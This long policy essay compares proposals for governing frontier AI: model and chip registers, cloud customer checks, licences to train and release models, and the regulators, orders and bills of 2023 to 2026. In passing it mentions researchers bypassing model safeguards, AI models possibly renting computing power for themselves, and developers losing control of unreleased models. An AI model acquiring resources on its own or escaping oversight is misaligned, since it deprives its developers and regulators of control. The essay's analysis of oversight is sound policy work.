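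Enforcement of the plan depends largely on its ban on using unregistered models, which would apply to customers as well as developers. A hospital buying an AI service would have a reason to ask for proof of registration, so the government would need fewer inspectors. The ban would be harder to enforce for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model from a website has no supplier to ask, and officials could hardly pursue everyone who had a copy.

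Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to help law enforcement see which companies deserved attention. Nearly everyone who complied would be harmless, and complying would be easy, so the companies that avoided it would stand out. But this works only if the government has some other way of learning that an unregistered model exists.

The article did not say exactly when developers should register their models. A year later, Hadfield returned to the idea with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues in *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposed registration before public deployment. Under that rule, a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never have to register it. Anthropic's 2023 suggestion that developers register large training runs in advance would cover that case.

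### Chips

The best training chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each in 2023, and AI companies were buying them by the thousand. The Center for AI Policy reasoned that a government that knew where the chips went would know who could train a powerful model, so the group wanted the parties to report every transfer of ownership. It credited RAND with the argument for tracking chips. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, spent much of 2023 urging Congress to monitor the hardware.

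In testimony to a House committee in June, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed that companies report large training runs, large models, and computing clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips. He gave 10^26 operations as an example of a large run, and the White House chose the same figure four months later. In an August Washington Post article, summarised in GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), he argued for overseeing hardware, training and deployment together.

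A register of chip transfers can miss a large cluster if its chips are bought separately. If ten shell companies each bought 500 chips and installed them in the same building, the register would contain ten modest purchases with no obvious connection, while a cluster report would show all 5,000 chips in one place, but only if whoever assembled them filed it. Transfer reports are harder to avoid at the first sale, because few companies make these chips and they have a lot to lose by lying, but the record becomes less reliable with each resale.

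Smuggling is the obvious weakness of a chip register. CNAS (2023) noted that about $570 million worth of American chips of all kinds had reached Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022, despite sanctions. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that AI chip smuggling had probably been extensive enough to significantly undermine American controls on China. A register would at least identify the last lawful owner, whom investigators could ask to produce the chips. But without inspections, the owner could still report having the chips months after they had left the country.

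### Cloud customers

A developer can also use chips without owning any. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They preferred rental with customer checks, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but an exporter cannot take back a chip.

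Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has paid for without looking at its data. Egan and Heim suggested starting customer checks at about the compute used for GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of projects. A customer nearing that level would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and the general purpose of the work. It would also have to give details such as the home address and nationality of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would check these against government records and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose.

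The government would receive reports only on customers that matched a high-risk profile, for example because they had strong ties to a country of concern, could not explain their funding, or had asked for far more computing power than leading models needed. Egan and Heim also mention that an AI model might try to rent computing power for itself, which is another reason to check that the customer is a genuine legal entity.

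A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Training a model and running a popular one both take many chips, and some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing that hides a customer's work even from the provider. As a partial solution, Egan and Heim proposed looking at how the chips are networked, which customers specify when ordering and which tends to differ between the two uses. A bigger problem is that a company training on its own chips has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might be required to monitor themselves and keep records, but left this for further research.

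To get customer checks sooner, Matheny proposed writing them into federal contracts with cloud companies. Fist and colleagues likewise wanted to use federal contracts to impose safety practices on AI and cloud firms. Using contracts would need no new regulator, but would reach only companies that sell to the government.

### One training run in three registers

Suppose a start-up plans to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It rents 25,000 H100 chips from an American cloud company that bought them a year earlier. At the 40% efficiency used in the earlier examples, the run takes 2,778 hours, or about 116 days.

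The chip register has an entry from the previous year, when the cloud company received 25,000 chips, so officials know about the capacity long before training starts. They do not learn about the start-up, or whether anyone is using the chips to train a model rather than to answer customers' questions.

The cloud company learns who the start-up is when they sign the contract. It expects to bill for 25,000 chips × 2,778 hours, or about 69 million chip-hours. It can only estimate how many operations this represents. Chips running at full speed would perform 2.5×10^26 operations in that time, but the cloud company may not know that the start-up will achieve only 40% of that speed, so a regulator would have to prescribe an assumed speed. In 2023 the size of the order might have been enough for a report to the government, since no model on the market had used so much computation. By late 2026 runs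 of this size are no longer unusual, and a start-up with respectable investors could remain in the cloud company's files without the government learning of it.

The entry in the model register comes last, shortly before release. It is the only record that describes the model itself, including its training data and whether it is good at finding flaws in software. It depends on the developer's honesty and on how well they have tested the model.

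The records are more useful together. If a customer pays for 69 million chip-hours and no model appears on the register, officials have a reason to ask why. But someone has to compare the records, and under Egan and Heim's scheme the cloud companies would keep most of the billing records. For a large company that owns its chips, officials could compare only the chip register and the company's own filing.

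### Notice or condition

If a register exists only to inform the government, a developer that fails to file has broken a reporting rule, but its model remains legal. Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration to be a condition of operating, so an unregistered model would be illegal to deploy or use. That gives developers a much stronger reason to file. But a clerical failure at one company could also put all of its customers in breach of the law, so a sensible version would need a grace period.

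A conditional register still differs from a licence, because officials cannot refuse a complete and truthful filing. The difference is fairly small, however, because an office that can remove a model from the register can take it off the market. Under the 2023 plan, the office would do so for bad disclosures, but a later legislature could let it remove unsafe models too, which would make registration close to a deployment licence. That possibility may lead supporters of licensing to favour a register as a first step and opponents to resist it.

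A government can also secure compliance with ordinary penalties if it imposes them. Egan and Heim give the example of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires American banks to report large cash transactions. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Secrets, evasion and unread filings

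A model register would hold descriptions of many AI companies' closely guarded training methods in one office, which would interest foreign intelligence services. Hadfield and colleagues answered that the office would be highly secure, that officials would have a duty of confidentiality, and that developers would not hand over the models themselves. Keeping the models out of the register would limit the damage from a leak, but a good description of a new method could still be valuable to a rival. Asking for less detail would be safer, but officials would learn less about what the model might do.

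Customer checks raise a smaller version of the problem. A cloud company can do them with billing and network data it already has, without opening customers' files. But it would still hold their home addresses and identity numbers, and might have to share some information with competitors to catch customers who split their purchases between companies.

An AI developer could avoid notice by splitting a project among several cloud companies. If the start-up's 10^26 FLOP were spread evenly across ten of them, each would see only 10^25. Some bank customers similarly broke up their deposits when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Splitting one training run between distant data centres slows it, because the chips must keep exchanging results, but a developer may accept the delay. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies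 share information, although they warn that antitrust law may restrict this.

Training abroad is harder to regulate. American rules would apply to American cloud companies wherever their customers were, and Egan and Heim point out that most cloud providers were American. They wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, as governments have done for banks through the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Until other countries did so, a developer could avoid the cloud rules by using a foreign provider. The ban on unregistered models would still prevent a foreign developer from lawfully selling its services in the United States. That matters to a company seeking American customers, but not to a criminal group or a hostile army.

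Some critics of registration worry more that an agency would collect filings it cannot use than that companies would evade the rules. The banking precedent partly supports them. The 2024 federal budget provided $229 million for the Treasury unit that handles banks' reports, including money for 350 staff, yet shell companies have still caused it trouble. Egan and Heim replied that their scheme would involve only a few cloud companies and a few customers. Hadfield and colleagues argued that officials would acquire expertise by running the register. Both replies are plausible for models, where a small team could read every filing. They are weaker for chips, since a register of every transfer would soon contain a great many entries, most of no interest.

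### The federal order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the closest the United States came to combining these ideas. Developers of models above its compute threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

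The legal basis for the reports from developers and cluster owners was the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information, so the White House could act without waiting for Congress. In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Matheny had urged the government to use the law to require reports on large clusters, training runs and models.

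The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 and a system of quarterly reports for developers and cluster owners that September. It had finalized neither when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Advocates had moved faster by avoiding Congress, but this also meant a new president could end the duty without Congress.

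### New York's register of developers

New York put its register in a statute, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registration clause, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

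This makes registration a condition of operating, as Hadfield and colleagues wanted, but the register collects very different information. A developer must give its names, addresses and contacts, and a list of its owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%, and many have no such owner. The statement contains nothing about a model's size, training data or capabilities. New York has therefore created a register of developers that contains little information worth stealing. The state will publish the list of companies that have filed, without their contact details.

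Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change materially. Those that fail to file, or to correct false information, can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in about that much every minute. The fine alone is unlikely to influence such a company, though it might be embarrassed to be missing from a public list.

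Information about the models comes from other parts of the Act, which require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full text for five years, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The incident reports will be more sensitive than the register. Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

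New York is also testing how much staff such a system needs. The new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened the registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A handful of people can maintain a list of perhaps a dozen companies, but judging whether an incident report describes a minor fault or an early sign of something dangerous will take engineers. The fees that developers pay under the Act could fund them.

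## Licences to train and to release a model

Unlike a register, a licensing system lets officials refuse permission to train or release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* contains the fullest licensing design of 2023. In it, Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways to make developers follow safety standards. Licensing is the strictest, and they expressed more reservations about it than other advocates did.

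### From voluntary standards to a deployment licence

The mildest approach is self-certification, in which developers voluntarily follow agreed safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues had doubts about voluntary schemes, but they wanted governments to encourage self-certification because regulators often build on standards an industry already uses. European product safety law has worked this way since the 1980s. The law might require a product to be sufficiently robust, and technical standards define "sufficiently robust".

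A legislature could go further by making the standards compulsory and appointing a supervisor to enforce them. The supervisor could demand documents, inspect sites, fine offenders and publish their names, as financial regulators do. In extreme cases it could bar a company from the market, for example if the company ignored explicit instructions to stop releasing models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage. But such a supervisor mostly acts after a company has broken the rules, when a dangerous model may already be in use.

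To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met the safety standards, and it would have to keep meeting them to keep the licence. The developer and outside experts would both test the model for dangerous capabilities and check how reliably it does what people intend. The results would determine how the developer could release the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four outcomes, which the table lists with their examples.

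| Assessed risk | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even if users later enhance the model | A chatbot that can answer some high-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Allowed, with close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but also, without safeguards, predict pathogens that would evade them | Restricted, with checks on users, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
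| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture | None; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

The closest comparison is with drugs, which companies can sell only after proper testing, but the comparison is weakest on the tests. A drug company tests its product against a particular disease, using methods that regulators have refined for decades. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that tests of frontier models were at an early stage. They wanted tests that worked the same way on every model, relied less on the evaluator's judgement and gave strong evidence of danger. A licensing office that refused a licence based on the tests available in 2023 would have had trouble defending its decision.

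### Why a licence to release may come too late

A deployment licence would not prevent a model from being stolen or leaked before release. Release is also gradual, since staff and paid testers use a model before the public does. Some developers may never release a model, and instead use it to invent things and sell the inventions. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that a development licence might also be useful.

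Events have strengthened the point about internal use. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Rules that apply only from public release don't cover those models.

Officials would decide on a development licence before the model existed, so they would have to judge the developer. They might ask whether it could protect the model from theft, whether it kept a record of risks and safety incidents, and whether it had assessed the risks of the planned run. They could also limit how far each model goes beyond the last. Anderljung and colleagues mention standards that would define a large jump as a multiple of earlier training compute. Under a fourfold limit, a developer whose largest model had taken 2.5×10^25 FLOP could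 use up to 10^26 on the next. Developers often save copies of a model partway through training, and a licence could require them to test those copies for dangerous capabilities before continuing.

Governments require approval for development less often than for sale, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing and fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

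The pathogen comparison fits the theft problem well, because a thief can multiply a stolen sample as easily as copy a stolen model. But the government has a list of dangerous pathogens, while an AI developer would apply for a licence before anyone knew whether its model was dangerous. Experimental aircraft are a closer comparison here, because test flights are meant to show how the aircraft behaves. Their certificate restricts how the owner may conduct the test, and a development licence could do the same.

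### Waiting for evidence of danger

Anderljung and colleagues would not have required a licence to train or release a model in 2023, because they wanted evidence of possible large-scale harm first. They warned that premature rules could become hard to change and could burden research on making AI reliable, which would worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve. They argued that governments should first invest in tests and expert staff, and could subsidise small developers' compliance costs.

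This was too little by the standards of the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a licensing law immediately. The July paper's own reasoning gives some support to that complaint. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unnoticed, yet they make evidence of danger a condition for the strictest rules. If they are right about the capabilities, the evidence might not appear until after the model has spread.

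Most of the safety practices do not depend on a licence. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that leading AI companies should assess a model's risks before release, and 94% that they should do so before training. The survey covered what companies should do rather than what the law should require, but a supervisor could have made both assessments compulsory in 2023. Without a licence requirement, though, a developer could go ahead after a poor result, and the supervisor could respond only afterwards. Congress could also have created a licensing power but delayed its use until models showed agreed signs of danger. That would have met much of the advocates' concern about delay without subjecting the models of 2023 to a process that nobody was ready to run.

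### Two stricter proposals

The Center for AI Policy's 2023 draft, which has a test of adequate safeguards and a fast track for harmless systems, is close in substance to the July paper's two licences. The main difference is timing, because the group wanted to start with the kind of systems companies were already selling, including those at GPT-4's level and some weaker ones.

In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter to members of Congress dated 25 October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute called for tiers of licences for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the toughest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. To get permission to deploy an advanced system, a developer would have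 to demonstrate that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

This burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Under the July paper, the developer could release the model with careful monitoring, and if no problems emerged for perhaps a year, officials could treat it as posing no severe risk. Under the October letter, the developer would not have demonstrated safety and would get no licence. Because tests were immature in 2023, that rule could have blocked most advanced models. Some of the Future of Life Institute's supporters would have counted this as a success, since many had signed a March letter asking for a pause.

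Benefits are also hard to weigh, because those of a general-purpose model depend on what its users eventually do with it, whereas a drug treats a particular condition. The two groups also wanted a licensing body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd choice because that agency does not approve each car model before sale. It sets standards and orders recalls, and American car makers certify their own vehicles.

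### One model under the three proposals

Suppose the start-up from the earlier example, with its 25,000 rented chips and a planned run of 10^26 FLOP, wants to build a general-purpose assistant for scientists. Under the July paper's scheme, with both licences in force, it would apply before training and submit its security plan and risk assessment. The Center for AI Policy would also require it to apply before training. The fast track might suit a weather-forecasting system that met the definition, but is unlikely to suit a general-purpose model that is good at biology. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked for control over deployment and did not mention permission to train, so under their proposal the start-up could begin training immediately.

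At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the chips cost $1.2 million a day and the whole run about $139 million. Leaving them idle for a month while waiting for a decision would add $36 million, or about a quarter. The start-up could avoid this by renting the chips after it got the licence, but only if it knew when to expect an answer. Neither Anderljung and colleagues nor Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed a deadline for deciding.

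After training, outside experts test the model and find that it can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would evade vaccines. Under the July paper's scheme, the start-up could get a deployment licence on condition that it checked who its users were, restricted fine-tuning and watched for misuse. It could not meet those conditions if it released the parameters for anyone to download. The Center for AI Policy's test of adequate safeguards would probably lead to similar conditions. Under the October letter, the model would also have to pass tests for bias and manipulation, and the start-up would then have to persuade officials that the vaccines were worth the remaining risk of a pandemic. It might succeed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk, so the decision would depend largely on how cautious the officials were.

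If the experts found instead that the model could design a pandemic pathogen and have it manufactured, officials would refuse release under all three proposals. The model would still be on the start-up's computers, where someone could steal it, and a licence for deployment alone would not require the start-up to protect it. With a development licence, the start-up would already have strong security, and officials could require approval for further experiments. The Center for AI Policy's proposal would also give officials emergency powers to shut down the project.

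A user might discover a way around a model's safeguards six months after officials license it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before large updates. They also want developers to have the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. If officials revoke the licence, the developer can switch off its online service the same day. This could be dangerous if a hospital relied on the service, so Anderljung and colleagues advise against uses where a sudden withdrawal would put people at risk. For an open-weight model, revoking the licence would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not affect those already downloaded.

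### Feasibility, open weights and free speech

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing altogether in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They regarded it as a form of non-proliferation, an attempt to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands by limiting who can build them. They argued that this works only if everyone complies, and that compliance becomes harder to enforce as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. They also thought licensing would leave people dependent on a few companies' models, so that a flaw in one could spread to many products. They preferred making society more resilient to misuse.

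Some of the evidence for their view comes from advocates of regulation. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher, which did better on many tests, by December of that year. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 imitating ChatGPT by fine-tuning a Meta model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the abilities of the larger models they imitate.

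A licence is therefore unlikely to keep a capability scarce for good, but it could delay its spread. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. They also wanted other defences alongside regulation, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. The disagreement is partly about how useful a delay of a year or two would be. It could help a lot against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. It would help less with a model that might escape human control, unless someone finds a way to control such models in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about enforcement is strong against a licence for models that many people can afford to train, but much weaker against one for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide.

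A more practical problem is that regulators may not have enough experts to review every open-weight model. Critics of the Center for AI Policy had counted 3,276 Llama 2 models. If each took one expert a week to review, the full set would take 63 years, so their fear of a rubber stamp was reasonable. The worry extends beyond open-weight models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that a proposed requirement for testing before release would bind only as far as the testing agency had the capacity to keep up.

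Officials could avoid reviewing thousands of variants by deciding once, before the original developer publishes the parameters. They would have to assume that users would remove the safeguards and improve the model, as Anderljung and colleagues do when they define a model with no severe risk. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have to meet a higher standard than companies that keep control of theirs. This higher standard seems justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for the modified Llama 2 models that worried the critics.

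In the United States, a licence to publish a model could also conflict with freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before publishing. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged the need for an export licence to publish encryption code. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not a binding precedent. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and act quickly, with prompt review by a court. If publishing a model's parameters counts as speech, the October letter conflicts with *Freedman* by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

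Supporters of licensing can reply that parameters are closer to a machine than to a book, since nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. They can also argue that a licence to run an online service, or to train a model in a data centre, regulates a business activity rather than a publication. These replies work fairly well against the companies that most advocates had in mind, but a developer who gives parameters away would have a better claim to protection.

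### The restrictions of June 2026

The federal government first used something like a licence in 2026, but it followed none of the designs proposed in 2023. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the order to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities, including the ability to find unknown software flaws. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It could not exclude only foreigners at short notice,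 so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited an export regulation that allows it to require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

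Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, but the order was issued as if it already had that authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or source code. The government could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on those answers. However, export rules on technology do not usually treat the mere possibility of access as a release. In addition, the regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

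One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model was informational material, which a sanctions law exempts from control partly to protect free access to information. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. According to Digital Policy Alert, it ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

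OpenAI's case was less formal. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. Fortune (2026) called this "an improvised licensing regime". The administration lifted the limits in early July, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that permission for the release was neither required nor granted, pointing out that the June executive order bars compulsory federal licensing of AI releases.

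The critics' description was almost literally true of Anthropic, because the company legally needed a licence, though it was an export licence. OpenAI received only a request and was not legally required to comply, although it may have felt unable to refuse so soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The episode supports one part of the 2023 designs, since officials were able to withdraw an online model within a day and then restore it to selected users. But the government published no safety standard for Anthropic to meet, and it sent its order to that company alone, in a confidential letter. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the two were already in dispute over military use of the company's models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks,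 President Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that restricting the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy for winning the AI race. Both objections could also apply to a licensing law, but published standards and a right of appeal would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

### Three bills in Congress

By 2026 licensing was no longer the usual request. CSIS found an emerging consensus around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI had also changed its position. It wanted compulsory federal tests before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could deploy its model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which called for binding standards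 and independent audits. The letter did not ask for licensing, though it described its requests as a minimum.

Lawmakers have nevertheless continued to propose giving the government power to block models. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before they could reach the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft of September 2026 would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

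*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, the government could block dangerous models, and states could keep stronger laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
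| Approval needed before release | Yes | No | No, but the government can block release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | Approval required for each advanced model | No | Yes |
| Status | Introduced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill | Discussion draft |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a deployment licence in the 2023 sense of the term. It would keep a model unreleased until officials approve it, whereas the SAFE AI Act would let a developer that meets the standards go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. An understaffed regulator would therefore tend to delay models under the MONITOR Act and let them through under the SAFE AI Act.

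The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which addresses the gap that Anderljung and colleagues identified in licensing only release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew or how much they put into developing them, and to keep humans in meaningful control. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. These measures would give officials much of the same control over training as a development licence, though none is called one. The Act would also include civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer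 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan removed that provision from the revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

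Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face the main requirements until the middle of 2028. The emergency powers would start almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three bills, but President Trump could veto any of them. A statute like the MONITOR Act would override the ban on compulsory licensing in the June executive order, which gives the president a reason to refuse to sign one.

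## The regulator: who would decide, inspect and punish

The main federal bills of 2026 would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. In 2023 there was no agreement on where it should go. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute took the road-safety agency as a model, the Center for AI Policy wanted a new authority for AI and its hardware, and IBM wanted no new agency.

### A new agency or the existing ones

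At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus both asked for a dedicated AI regulator, preferably an international one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*. Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent, and Marcus compared the regulator to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both comparisons imply that the model itself is the hazard, whoever uses it. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead asked Congress to regulate AI "at the point of risk", which meant regulating its uses.

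In written answers to the senators, Montgomery (2023) proposed stricter rules for riskier uses, enforced by agencies that already had technical expertise. IBM also wanted a way to identify harms that those agencies had no power to address. In an article for The Hill, Montgomery argued that America had a "checkered history" with new regulatory agencies and should invest in existing ones.

IBM's case is strong for most uses of AI, but weak for the large training runs that worried the safety groups. If a bank used a model to assess loans and a hospital used the same model to read scans, IBM's plan would have banking regulators check the first use and the FDA the second, and both would know what a bad result looks like. But if the model could also help someone make a pathogen, the danger would exist before any bank or hospital bought it, and no existing agency had the job of looking for it during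 training. IBM's search for gaps would presumably reveal this one, and Congress would then have to give someone that job.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy turned its 2023 proposal into a draft bill. It posted the text in March 2024, on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), and announced it on 9 April. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section (Zvi, in *RTFB*).

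The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. The agency would sort models into four tiers, using training compute as a starting point.

| Tier | Which models, at first | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
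| High concern | 10^26 FLOP or more, or capabilities that are dangerous or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | Agency to define within 12 months | Agency to set deployment requirements within 30 months |

For the top tier, the agency would consider factors such as whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the model was safe, and whether the model was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi thought no model in this tier could meet such conditions with existing techniques, so the tier would work as a ban. But the bill left the agency to define the tier, so it is hard to tell how much it would ban.

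A high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the parameters and deployment. A data centre operator would have to apply again after adding a substantial number of chips, and a developer after substantially changing its model or user base. Existing systems would be exempt. Developers of specialised systems, such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Zvi was uneasy that the examples of specialised systems included image generators, because a developer's stated purpose does not limit what its model can do.

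Officials would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider the developer's explanation of why the planned capabilities were safe, its theory of how those capabilities would develop, and its plan to halt if the predictions failed. For deployment, they would consider evidence that the model reliably behaved as intended and whether the developer had a way to monitor it and shut it down. By Zvi's count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, since nobody can monitor or recall the copies. The bill nevertheless directed officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decision.

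The scores would also reflect the applicant's reputation and resources. This makes the rules harder to game, because officials could refuse a company they had good reason to distrust even if it technically complied. But they could also refuse a company because its owner had annoyed the president. Zvi raised this possibility in 2024, and the confidential order against Anthropic in June 2026 has made it seem more plausible.

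### Decisions, appeals and punishments

Three people called "AI judges" would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The agency would choose the judges at random, and they would have 60 days to approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would have too few staff to meet this deadline, which the other licensing proposals lacked. For the start-up in the earlier examples, 60 days of idle chips would cost $72 million, about half the cost of the training run.

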